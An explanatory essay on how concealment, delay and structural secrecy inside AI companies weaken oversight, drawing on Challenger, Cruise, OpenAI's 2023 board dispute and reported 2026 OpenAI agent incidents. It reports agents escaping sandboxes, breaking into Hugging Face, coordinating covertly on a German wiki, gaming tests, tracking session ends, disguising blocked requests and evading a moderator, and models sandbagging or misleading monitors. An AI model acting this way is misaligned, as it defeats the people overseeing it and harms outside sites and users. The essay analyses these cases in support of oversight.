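# How secrecy inside AI companies undermines oversight of their systems

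## The condition of an AI system and the people who need to know it

Oversight of an AI system means checking what the system can do, how it behaves and whether the company that built it keeps it under control. Engineers and safety teams inside the company share this work with boards, outside auditors and government regulators. Most of them never observe the system themselves. They rely on other people to run the tests and write the reports, and they use those reports to decide whether a test may continue or a product may go on sale. If staff or executives withhold information, send it late or soften it, the overseers end up checking a description that no longer matches the system.

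*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with over 100 contributing experts, lists "information asymmetries" among the main obstacles to sound AI policy. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did in internal tests. They keep much of this private, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting trade secrets.

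### Models, agents and tests

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A developer (a company that trains a model) runs huge quantities of text, images and other data through the model, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. Pre-training, the most expensive stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves, largely by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. A system is a model together with the software around it, such as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful content. For example, ChatGPT is a system that uses the model GPT-5.

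A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to general-purpose models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, so a model stops qualifying as others overtake it. Giving such a model tools, such as a browser, a memory and the ability to run commands on a computer, makes it an AI agent, which can pursue a goal through many steps with little human help. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called the chain of thought, is one of the few sources of evidence about why an agent did something.

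An evaluation is a systematic test of a model. Developers test dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and the company's other machines. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI says it disables certain safeguards for these tests so that the results reflect what the model can really do. With a major release, the developer usually writes and publishes a system card, a document on the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. For most people outside the company, the system card is the fullest account of the model they will ever get.

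Developers also use models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that such a system is already operational and often runs with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than a public product. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, or let a model change experimental code and launch training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects to the word "exclusively" because it leaves out models that do sensitive work inside the company but are also available to customers. This broader definition suits oversight better, because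 an overseer needs to know what a model does in the developer's own infrastructure whether or not the public can also use it.

### What an overseer needs to know

The condition of a system is the set of facts that an overseer needs about it. Charnock and colleagues sort the facts about an internally used model into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and turn them into questions a developer could answer. Does the model work unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days? Has anyone tested whether it can consistently fool the programs that monitor it? About how many employees have access? With incidents and security added, the list for any frontier system looks roughly like this (the examples are invented):

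| Part of the condition | An example | Who usually learns it first |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The model can find unknown flaws in common software | Researchers who test it, or staff who use it daily |
| Test results | The model cheated in 3 runs out of 100 | The evaluation team |
| Incidents | An agent got out of its sandbox | The engineer on call, or the victim |
| State of the safeguards | A filter has been off for a week | The engineers who maintain it |
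| Where it runs | 400 employees use a model that the public has never heard of | Infrastructure staff and the managers who grant access |
| Security | An intruder could copy the weights | The security team, or the intruder |

Almost everyone in the right-hand column holds a fairly junior post at the developer. Incidents are the main exception. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It didn't find evidence that its own agents might have been involved until July 20, so the victim knew about the break-in before the developer did.

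Outsiders may learn about an AI company's security from an unexpected source, such as a document written for investors. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft of the weights. The company disclosed the pause in its IPO filing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, which draws on Reuters.

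### The overseers

An operator runs or supervises a system day to day and steps in when it fails. An overseer has a duty to check the system or its developer, and usually depends on operators for the facts. The overseer closest to the system is the company's own safety team, which can read logs and raw test results but answers to the same management that wants to release the product. The next overseer up is the board. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to the leadership. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees the company's safety practices.

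Outside the company, auditors check a developer against a stated standard. Research organisations can also investigate, as METR and Redwood Research did when they examined the agents' behaviour after the Hugging Face break-in. Government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. A regulator can demand the information that the law entitles it to. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessment still relies on public information and publicly available products. Customers, journalists and the wider public have no duty to check anything, but they bear the consequences.

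### An invented incident, from the log to the public

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model. Late on a Saturday, an agent is working through programming tasks in a sandbox that is meant to have no internet access. One task needs a file that the agent cannot get. The log then records a request to an outside website and a reply.

The log grows by thousands of lines an hour, and no one reads all of it. A monitoring program raises an alert only for patterns that someone has configured it to detect. Whether anyone sees this line therefore depends on a choice made months earlier, and in this case the line matches a pattern and triggers an alert.

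Suppose the engineer on call sees that traffic has left an AI agent's sandbox. A colleague may have misconfigured the firewall, or the agent may have found a way around it. To find out, she would have to stop the run and spend the night investigating. She instead blocks the website, lets the run continue and files a ticket: "Unexpected outbound traffic, blocked." She considers adding that the agent may have done this on purpose, but leaves it out because she isn't sure.

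Her manager reads the ticket on Monday, along with forty others. Company rules require a safety review when an agent breaks its limits, but not for a network fault. He has to decide which this was and whether to tell the safety team. Based on the ticket, he files it as a network fault.

The executive in charge of research gets a monthly summary with the line "two containment faults, both fixed". She could ask what "containment" means here. She must also decide whether to delay the release, whether to warn the website's owner and whether to raise the matter with the board. The line goes into the board papers unchanged.

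The board's safety committee meets for two hours each quarter. Its members have to be satisfied with what the company will tell the regulator. They can ask for the tickets behind the summary, but they accept the summary without them.

The regulator receives a filing from the company's lawyers that lists no incidents, because nothing met the company's own definition of one. An official at the regulator could demand the logs, but she would need some reason to suspect that they showed something the filing left out. She must also decide how much of the filing to publish.

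The public gets an AI agent's system card on launch day, and the card may contain just one sentence about minor configuration faults during testing. A hospital could rely on that card when deciding to give the agent access to its servers.

Everyone in this chain could defend what they wrote. Information can be lost in this way without anyone meaning to hide it, an effect the sociologist Diane Vaughan called structural secrecy. If the engineer had written that the agent got round the firewall, and the executive had deleted the sentence before the board met, the committee would have read the same line. It could not have told from its papers that the omission was deliberate. Sending every ticket to the board would not solve the problem, because the board could not read them all. Somebody has to select what to pass on, and everyone further up depends on that person's judgement and honesty.

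By OpenAI's account, the events before the Hugging Face break-in followed a similar course. Around May 26 an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent posting on an improvised message board, which agents had set up on a server meant for software packages. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation whose agents were using the server as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The server failed on July 4, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator rights on it. OpenAI writes that the message board was not apparent at that point to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, although responders had described it eight days earlier. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

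OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It does not say that anyone hid anything, but the report is its own account of its failure, though outside advisers validated key findings. The company has since narrowed engineers' discretion. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviours require escalation. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company was rolling out a new process for raising safety issues internally.

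Such rules help when a message does not reach managers, but they help less when managers receive it and do not act. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's managers failed to act, citing emails in which employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing.

### Trusting the machine and trusting the people

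When the official in the invented story accepts a clean filing, she assumes that the tests revealed how the model really behaves and that the people who saw the results passed them on intact. If either assumption is wrong, she still gets the same clean filing.

An AI system's behavior under testing and monitoring may be misleading. Bengio and colleagues find that models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, and that some have deliberately underperformed in experiments, which researchers call sandbagging. In September 2026 OpenAI itself disclosed cases in which AI systems "hid errors", in the words of the headline of The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). There is weaker evidence for the broader claim that some internal models concealed how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations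 to satisfy human monitors. That claim comes from an Axios report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, retold in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

When a model may behave differently under test, oversight depends more on what the developer's staff report. The signs of such behavior appear in the model's chain of thought, in logs and in odd results that an engineer notices, and the developer holds all of these. Automatic monitoring speeds up only the first step in getting this information to overseers. OpenAI's new monitors notify its own security and research staff, who then decide what to pass on.

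### Why the dependence is heavier than for a bridge or a drug

People also rely on experts' reports about bridges and medicines, but a public inspector can examine a bridge's steel without relying on the builder's account, and a laboratory independent of the manufacturer can buy a drug and analyse it. An unreleased model sits on the developer's computers, so outsiders can see it only if the developer lets them. They cannot build a copy to study, since a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any available to the public.

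The difference between AI and drugs is one of degree, because drug regulators also rely on trial data that the manufacturer collected. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing, and that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time monitoring data. The timing of these submissions helps drug regulators, because a regulator who has the protocol knows that a trial exists and can notice when its results fail to arrive. Under the American and European AI rules of 2025, Kwon and Casper found, regulators could not reliably determine for themselves which internal systems existed or what they could do. With a released product, regulators can at least learn from user complaints, studies and press coverage.

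The model that did most to drive the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by CyberScoop, "was only used by a small number of OpenAI personnel". No outside tester could have bought access to it, yet its actions reached another company's production servers.

A model's condition also changes faster than that of a bridge or a pill. Each round of training can alter its behaviour, sometimes in ways the developer did not intend. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the breach; in one run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

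A model can behave very differently in different settings, even when its weights are unchanged. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident, a model's tendency to attack the infrastructure around it could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. A test result is therefore of little use to an overseer who does not know which version of the model the developer tested and which safeguards were on.

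## Concealment, silence, delay and legitimate confidentiality

A filing can lack a fact because someone removed it, because it got lost as it was passed up through the company, or because nobody looked for it. Removing it is the clearest case of concealment, which means knowingly withholding information relevant to a system's condition from an overseer who has a right to receive it.

An engineer meets all four conditions if she sees an agent leave its sandbox, knows that company rules require her to tell the safety team, and deletes the log entry instead. None of the following cases meets all four. If she withholds next year's price list, she is guarding a business secret, because the list contains no information about how the agent behaves. If the monitor was off and nobody saw the escape, the company doesn't know about it, perhaps through its own fault, and so isn't concealing it. If she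 honestly mistakes the escape for a firewall fault and files it as one, she has made an error. If she does tell the safety team, and no law, contract or promise entitles anyone outside the company to hear of the escape, the company's silence towards outsiders is confidentiality, however alarming the escape, and critics should direct their objections at the rules.

The right to be told a fact can come from a statute, a contract with an auditor, the company's own procedures or a public commitment. "Knowingly" refers to what the person holding the information understood at the time, which outsiders can usually establish only from emails, drafts or testimony.

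The philosopher Sissela Bok defined secrecy more broadly in *Secrets* (1982). Lee (2011), in *Bok*, a page of extracts from the book, quotes her as saying that to keep a secret from someone is to block information or evidence from reaching that person, "and to do so intentionally". Her definition does not require that the other person have any right to know, so a surprise party counts. This fits her view of secrets, since she presumes that a lie is wrong until someone justifies it but makes no such presumption about a secret. When an overseer has a right to a fact, however, a developer that withholds it has to justify doing so, much as a liar has to justify a lie.

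### Seven ways to keep a fact back

Suppose agents escaped from a developer's sandbox three times in May. The developer must report such incidents to a regulator by the end of June, and the model goes on sale in August.

| Form | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| False statement | Writes that no agent left its sandbox |
| True but misleading statement | Writes that agents stayed inside in 99.9% of runs, when all three escapes involved the newest model |
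| Omission | Fills in the rest of the form and leaves out the incidents |
| Delay | Reports the escapes in October |
| Narrow scope | Reports on "released products" only, when the agents ran on an unreleased model |
| Mild label | Reports "three network configuration faults" |
| Choosing not to look | Turns off the monitor that would have caught a fourth escape |

A regulator with the logs can refute the false statement at once, but the accurate percentage would pass the same check. The regulator would have to think to ask which model was involved.

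Delay is harder to judge, since every report takes time to write. A late report amounts to concealment when the developer knows that an overseer is about to make a decision that depends on the fact, and withholds the fact until the decision has been made. Here the regulator could have intervened before the sale but finds out only afterwards. A developer that spends a week in June checking whether there were three escapes or four is not concealing them.

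Every sentence in the report can be true if its scope is narrow. When the regulator's form covers only released products, a developer that completes it has answered the question, and the form is at fault for the omission. But the developer has concealed the escapes if it lobbied for that wording because it knew they had happened outside its released products.

A reporting duty usually attaches to a category, such as "security incident", so whoever picks the category also decides whether the duty applies. *Concerted ignorance*, a sociological paper on cover-ups, describes an everyday form of mislabelling in which organisations present firings as resignations and resignations as firings. The right label for an AI agent's actions may be open to real dispute. After OpenAI's agents took over parts of a German wiki in 2026, a researcher called it a hacking attempt and OpenAI disagreed, according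 to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*.

### Choosing not to look

The developer that turns off its monitor doesn't fit the four conditions neatly. Nobody knows about a fourth escape, so strictly speaking nobody can withhold it. Courts have faced the same difficulty with defendants who deliberately avoided knowing what they were doing, and they call this avoidance wilful blindness.

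The US Supreme Court set out the test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. According to FindLaw's summary, the defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. The Court treated such people as if they knew because they "can almost be said" to have known the critical facts, as quoted in *Willful Blindness* (Childs, 2024), a document for Vermont's legislature. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that the majority's reasons for substituting one for the other were unconvincing.

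The Court meant its test for wilful blindness to be harder to meet than those for recklessness or negligence. A negligent developer doesn't think to test whether its model can break into computers, though it should. A reckless developer realises that the model might be able to and releases it anyway. A wilfully blind developer is almost certain that the model can, and cancels the test so that there will be no result.

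The majority's rule makes more sense for oversight than Kennedy's, because under his a developer could reduce its reporting duties by testing less. Since the majority's rule requires a real belief, it also protects a team that skips a test for lack of time and suspects nothing. But the case was about patents, and whether wilful blindness counts as knowledge under a given AI law depends on how that law describes the duty.

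### What Vaughan found in the Challenger records

On the evening of January 27, 1986, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a teleconference about the next morning's launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the solid rocket boosters, feared that the boosters' O-ring seals would fail in the cold. NASA launched the shuttle, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died.

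After the Challenger disaster, the press said that NASA managers had known the danger and broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. Diane Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, reports that the engineering documents and more than 9,000 pages of interviews she went through in the National Archives contradicted this account.

Vaughan found what she calls the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from their own standards as normal. In 1981 shuttle engineers found O-ring damage where they had expected none. They analysed it and believed that they had fixed the cause, and the next flight showed no damage. Tests also showed that a second ring would hold if the first one failed, so they classed the design as an acceptable risk. That decision became the precedent for later ones, and over the years the engineers accepted more and more damage. In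 her chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan explains why they did not recognise the warnings. Some were mixed, with a bad flight followed by a good one. Others looked like one-off events. Eventually damage became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

NASA had a review process meant to catch such errors. Before each launch, engineers presented their analysis at four successive levels, where people from other specialities challenged it. About 150 people took part in the review at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. But the engineers fixed any faults found at one level before moving to the next, so the data supporting their original judgement grew along the way. Top administrators depended on the project groups for their information, and safety staff heard of a problem only if engineers had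 already defined it as serious. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the organisation's structure kept people who could have stopped the flights from learning how serious the problem was.

The teleconference is a harder case. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. They had assembled their charts in a hurry, some of the data contradicted that limit, and managers at Marshall challenged them angrily. Thiokol's staff then left the line to confer, and four Thiokol managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers. The managers returned to the call and said they had re-examined the data. When Marshall's managers asked whether anyone had anything to add, no one spoke. The engineers in Utah still objected, but people at the other sites could not see them. The engineers also did not know that many people at those sites agreed with them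 and were preparing to cancel the launch.

Vaughan counts this silence as structural secrecy because everyone followed the usual rules about who speaks and when. Under the four conditions, the Thiokol managers' conduct looks worse. They had just overruled their own engineers, NASA was relying on the company's technical judgement, and they presented the reversal as the result of a fresh look at the data. But NASA's managers had heard the objections earlier that evening and could have asked the engineers by name. The known facts do not settle whether the four men meant to hide the disagreement or thought it no longer mattered.

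How an accident is diagnosed affects how it is remedied. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident described a "communication failure" and placed much of the blame on individual managers. Seventeen years later, foam from the fuel tank struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia, and the heat of re-entry destroyed the craft. NASA had classed foam damage as a maintenance problem since the first shuttle flight, though nobody had chosen that mild label to deceive. Vaughan writes in the NASA volume that the agency set up a new safety office after Challenger without giving it the direct authority the commission wanted, and that local safety offices still got their funding from the activities they were checking.

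### How an organisation misleads when no member lies

Many people contribute to a filing, and none of them asserts all of it. If five people in turn summarise a set of engineers' doubts, and each conscientiously passes on four doubts out of five, dropping the one that seems least important, only about a third of the doubts (0.8⁵) reach the top. The people at the top may then write "we know of no other concerns", misleading the regulator even though they believe what they wrote.

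Safety information can also go unreported because nobody thinks it is their job to report it. A talk at TSB's *Transportation Safety Summit*, a meeting held by Canada's transport accident investigators, described a near-miss between US Army helicopters and Air Force jets over Iraq in 1992. Members of both services learned of it from each other in a bar, but no one reported it. The next such encounter, in 1994, ended with two helicopters shot down and 26 people dead. The talk does not suggest that anyone in the bar deliberately withheld the information.

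In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that the same forces are at work in AI companies. Safety teams, product teams and leadership have different incentives and see different information, and each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to ask for stricter standards for the next. The argument relies on analogies with Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, not on fieldwork inside AI companies. Some of the evidence also fits the claim poorly. They cite safety researchers who resigned publicly because their employers put products first, but such resignations suggest that leaders heard the concern and disagreed with it. What happened at OpenAI is closer to what Vaughan means, because word of its agents' message board did not get from responders to leaders.

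Structural secrecy can turn into concealment. If an executive learns that her monthly summary leaves out two-thirds of the doubts raised, and keeps it that way because the short version is easier to defend, she is choosing to withhold those doubts from the board.

### The case for confidentiality

No company could work if it published everything. In *Secrecy at Work*, Costas and Grey find secrecy in every organisation, for ordinary purposes such as protecting knowledge from competitors and restricting access to information about clients and employees. In a passage that Lee quotes, Bok grounds the need for some secrecy in human autonomy, arguing that people need control over what others learn of their identity, plans, actions and property. Her argument about identity applies poorly to corporations, but her arguments about plans and property apply well. For example, a developer that had to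 publish its training methods would give its rivals knowledge it had spent heavily to acquire.

The case for delaying disclosure is especially strong for security holes. If a developer discovers a phrase that switches off a model's safeguards and announces it the same day, attackers can use it before customers can defend themselves. The fix may take another round of training. Confidentiality also protects the privacy of people who never agreed to take part in a safety debate, such as customers whose conversations appear in the logs that investigators read.

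Legal privilege, which keeps a client's exchanges with a lawyer confidential, lets an executive ask frankly whether she has to report something, when she might otherwise not ask. It covers only the conversation, so telling a lawyer about an escaped agent does not make the escape itself privileged. Some confidentiality is also justified during an investigation, because early explanations are often wrong. A company that announces on the first day that an engineer misconfigured the firewall may have to admit in the second week that the agent got through on its own.

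Confidentiality can even increase disclosure. Barkett and colleagues recommend an AI version of the anonymous, no-fault system through which American aviation staff report safety problems. People are more willing to report their own mistakes when the report goes to someone who can fix the cause and stays out of the news.

Kirkus Reviews' *Secrets* quotes a line from Bok's book saying that secrecy "both protects and thwarts" moral choice. Security, ongoing investigations and legal privilege can all justify confidentiality, but each can also be invoked when it doesn't apply. A security flaw no longer needs secrecy once it is patched, whoever runs an investigation can leave it "unfinished" for as long as they like, and a manager can copy a lawyer into every engineering discussion in the hope of making it privileged.

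### A test for telling them apart

Most confidentiality differs from concealment in that the developer keeps the fact only from the public, and not from those with a duty to check.

Most of the reasons above are reasons against publication, because attackers, rivals and reporters can all read what a company publishes. A regulator or an auditor can promise secrecy and read the documents on the company's premises. A developer that keeps a security hole from the regulator therefore needs a reason beyond the risk that attackers will learn about it.

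A developer may have a legitimate reason to keep information from overseers. Overseers sometimes leak information, suffer break-ins or hire people from competitors. Developers and outside evaluators disagree about how much a trade secret should cover, but a developer can often share a result without revealing the method behind it. For example, an auditor who needs to know that a model helped testers plan a cyberattack in 40 out of 100 attempts may not need to know how the developer trained it.

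Whether secrecy undermines oversight has to be assessed separately for each overseer, since a safety team may know things the board does not. The overseer must also be able to act on what it knows. A developer that tells one director but forbids him to tell the rest of the board has disclosed the information only in form.

Passing this test also does not prove that the silence is right, because the developer has a separate duty to people in danger, and telling the regulator does not fulfil it. If an agent breaks into a website, the site's owner needs a warning so that she can protect her users, even though she is not an overseer and has no duty to check the developer. A hospital that is about to give an agent access to its servers is in much the same position.

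### Four invented cases

A developer finds that a particular string of characters makes its model ignore its safety training. It tells its board's safety committee and the regulator within a day, and the public three weeks later, when the fix is ready, which is legitimate confidentiality. If the law required notice within days and the developer waited three weeks to tell the regulator, it would be concealing the flaw by delay, even though it had the same good reason not to tell the public.

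Suppose one team at an AI company knows that a new model is good at guessing passwords. A second team knows that the monitoring software goes down for maintenance on Sunday nights, and a third has scheduled the model to run unattended on Sundays. Each team accurately reports its own fact to its own manager, but nobody puts the three together. The board has a right to know about the danger, yet nobody is concealing it, because nobody has recognized it. This is structural secrecy, and the remedy is to make someone responsible for comparing the reports.

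Suppose an auditor's contract covers "all versions in use". The developer gives her the filtered public version and truthfully answers every question she asks about it. Its staff know that 300 colleagues use an unfiltered version, but they don't mention it because she hasn't asked. This case meets all four conditions. The contract gave her the right to know about the second version, so her not asking doesn't excuse the staff's silence.

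Suppose a team is testing whether a model can copy itself to an outside server, and two trial runs come close. Company policy is to report any confirmed success to the regulator. The head of the team cancels the remaining runs and writes to a colleague, "If we don't confirm it, we don't have to file it." She believes the model can probably do it and has acted to avoid finding out, which fits the legal description of wilful blindness. She also knows that two runs came close and that testing stopped early. If the regulator has a right to know the state of the testing as well as confirmed results, withholding those facts is ordinary concealment. If the policy covers only confirmed successes, her conduct is wilful blindness but not ordinary concealment. If she had stopped the runs because the budget ran out, before any result gave her cause for suspicion, she would at worst have been negligent.

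## Cases in which developers withheld or delayed information

The hardest fact to establish is usually when somebody at the company understood what had happened, and the company holds most of the evidence. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) finds at least three clocks running in a single AI incident. The relevant one for concealment runs from when the developer discovers the event to when it notifies an overseer. Months of delay before anyone notices an event are a sign of poor monitoring, but a company that knows for months and tells no one owes an explanation.

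### Cruise, October 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, knocking her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet under the car. She survived with serious injuries.

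Regulators most needed to know about the second movement, when the car dragged the pedestrian. A careful human driver might also have hit someone thrown in front of the car, but would not have driven on afterwards. Cruise's staff worked out what had happened within hours. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3, 2023.

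At those briefings, Cruise met the San Francisco mayor's office, the federal road safety agency (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had licensed its cars. Staff planned to play a video of the event without explaining what it showed. Nobody mentioned the dragging aloud, and Quinn Emanuel concluded that bad internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise's executives were preoccupied with press reports that blamed their car for a collision a human driver had caused. The company kept giving journalists an account that ended with the car's first stop, before the dragging. It also left the dragging out of the crash report it filed with NHTSA.

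The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full footage on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, accusing the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Cruise replied that it had played the whole video on October 3. Both accounts could be accurate if the connection failed during the part that showed the dragging.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed nine other executives in December. California's Public Utilities Commission later fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small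 penalty compared with the loss of its permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month after that agreement.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intention to mislead them. That finding is plausible for the briefings, since playing the whole video in a sense discloses the dragging. Still, anyone who saw an official watch the footage without reacting had reason to check that the official had noticed it. The written report, which omitted the dragging, is a clearer case of concealment and the best documented among the six cases here. NHTSA had a right to a complete account, people at Cruise knew about the dragging, and the company later admitted that the report was false.

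### OpenAI's board, November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board gave no examples. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave examples in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Only the last of these claims bears directly on the condition of an AI system. The fund concerns financial interests, and OpenAI regarded ChatGPT at the time as a modest research preview of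 a type of model it already sold.

Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) reports that Altman told OpenAI's board in late 2022 that a joint safety board had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4. When Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one. Hagey also writes that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and that Altman did not mention this during a long board meeting. According to the book, a director learned of the test after the meeting from an employee in a corridor.

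In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, gave a deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He testified that most of the supporting material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the stories with the people they concerned. He had sent the memo as a disappearing message because he feared a leak. The directors were therefore also working in secret as they tried to find out what Altman had kept from them, and they did not put the accusations to him before they dismissed him.

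Altman has said he strongly disagrees with Toner's recollection. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair and in March 2024 published a summary of the findings, but not the report itself. According to the summary, Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

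A board has a right to almost any fact about the company it governs, so the dispute is over what Altman said and what he knew. If Hagey's account of the approvals is right and Altman knew the true number, he knowingly told the board something false about a safeguard. Alternatively, he may have misremembered or repeated someone else's mistake. The Microsoft test looks more like an omission, provided he knew of it when the board met. Several people who worked closely with him give consistent accounts, though partly second-hand, and the documents that could settle the dispute remain private.

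### The German wiki, 2026

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was running agents on timed research tasks that required looking things up on the web. The agents were supposed to read pages but not write to them. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reconstructs how they wrote to pages anyway. A browser uses one type of request to fetch a page and normally uses another to submit changes. OpenAI's filter apparently blocked most requests of the second type. Some wiki software written more than 23 years ago accepts changes through either type, so an agent could edit a page with a request that the filter treated as reading.

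The agents passed one another answers and source links on DSEWiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), some tried to work out the random numbers behind the questions to predict the next ones. Others kept "heartbeat" pages to learn when their sessions were about to end. The agents also shared ways to escape the sandbox, including a trick that disguised a blocked request as traffic to a permitted Microsoft address.

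The dates below come from the researchers who uncovered the activity, as Willison and SiliconANGLE retell their report, and from OpenAI's correspondence with Congress.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 24 | Agents make their first edits to DSEWiki |
| June 2 | A moderator notices the posts and starts cleaning up |
| June 16 | A surge begins, with about 13,000 edits in a week |
| June 19 | Agents see that the moderator is deleting pages alphabetically and make backups whose names begin with ZZZ |
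| June 21 | Someone on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco browses the site |
| June 22 | The editing stops |
| July 1–2 | Agents make a last burst of edits |
| August 10 | Members of Congress ask OpenAI about other incidents |
| Late August | Outside researchers find the wiki |
| August 31 | OpenAI replies to Congress |
| September 4 | The researchers and Reuters publish |
| September 5 | OpenAI acknowledges the episode |

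Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, made the discovery with colleagues and without help from OpenAI. They were searching the open web for unauthorised agents after the Hugging Face break-in. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of software a program could write to with an ordinary page request, and its suggestions included early wikis. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits by the agents, while SiliconANGLE reported roughly 17,000 posts on DSEWiki and about 18,000 across all the sites the researchers examined.

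At first, the evidence linking the agents to OpenAI was circumstantial. About half the agents used names that suggested the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. But a prankster could have invented the names, and Azure has many customers. OpenAI acknowledged the link on September 5.

### When OpenAI knew about the wiki

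Two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four unnamed people said that some of the company's investigators wanted to examine a broader pattern of agent activity, but that others inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted. In the report, which NDTV carried, a spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident.

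That denial covers only the lawyers and does not address whether other people resisted a wider investigation or when officials first heard of the wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, also writes that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet. Reuters does not make this claim, so the allegation that stands is that a wider investigation met resistance.

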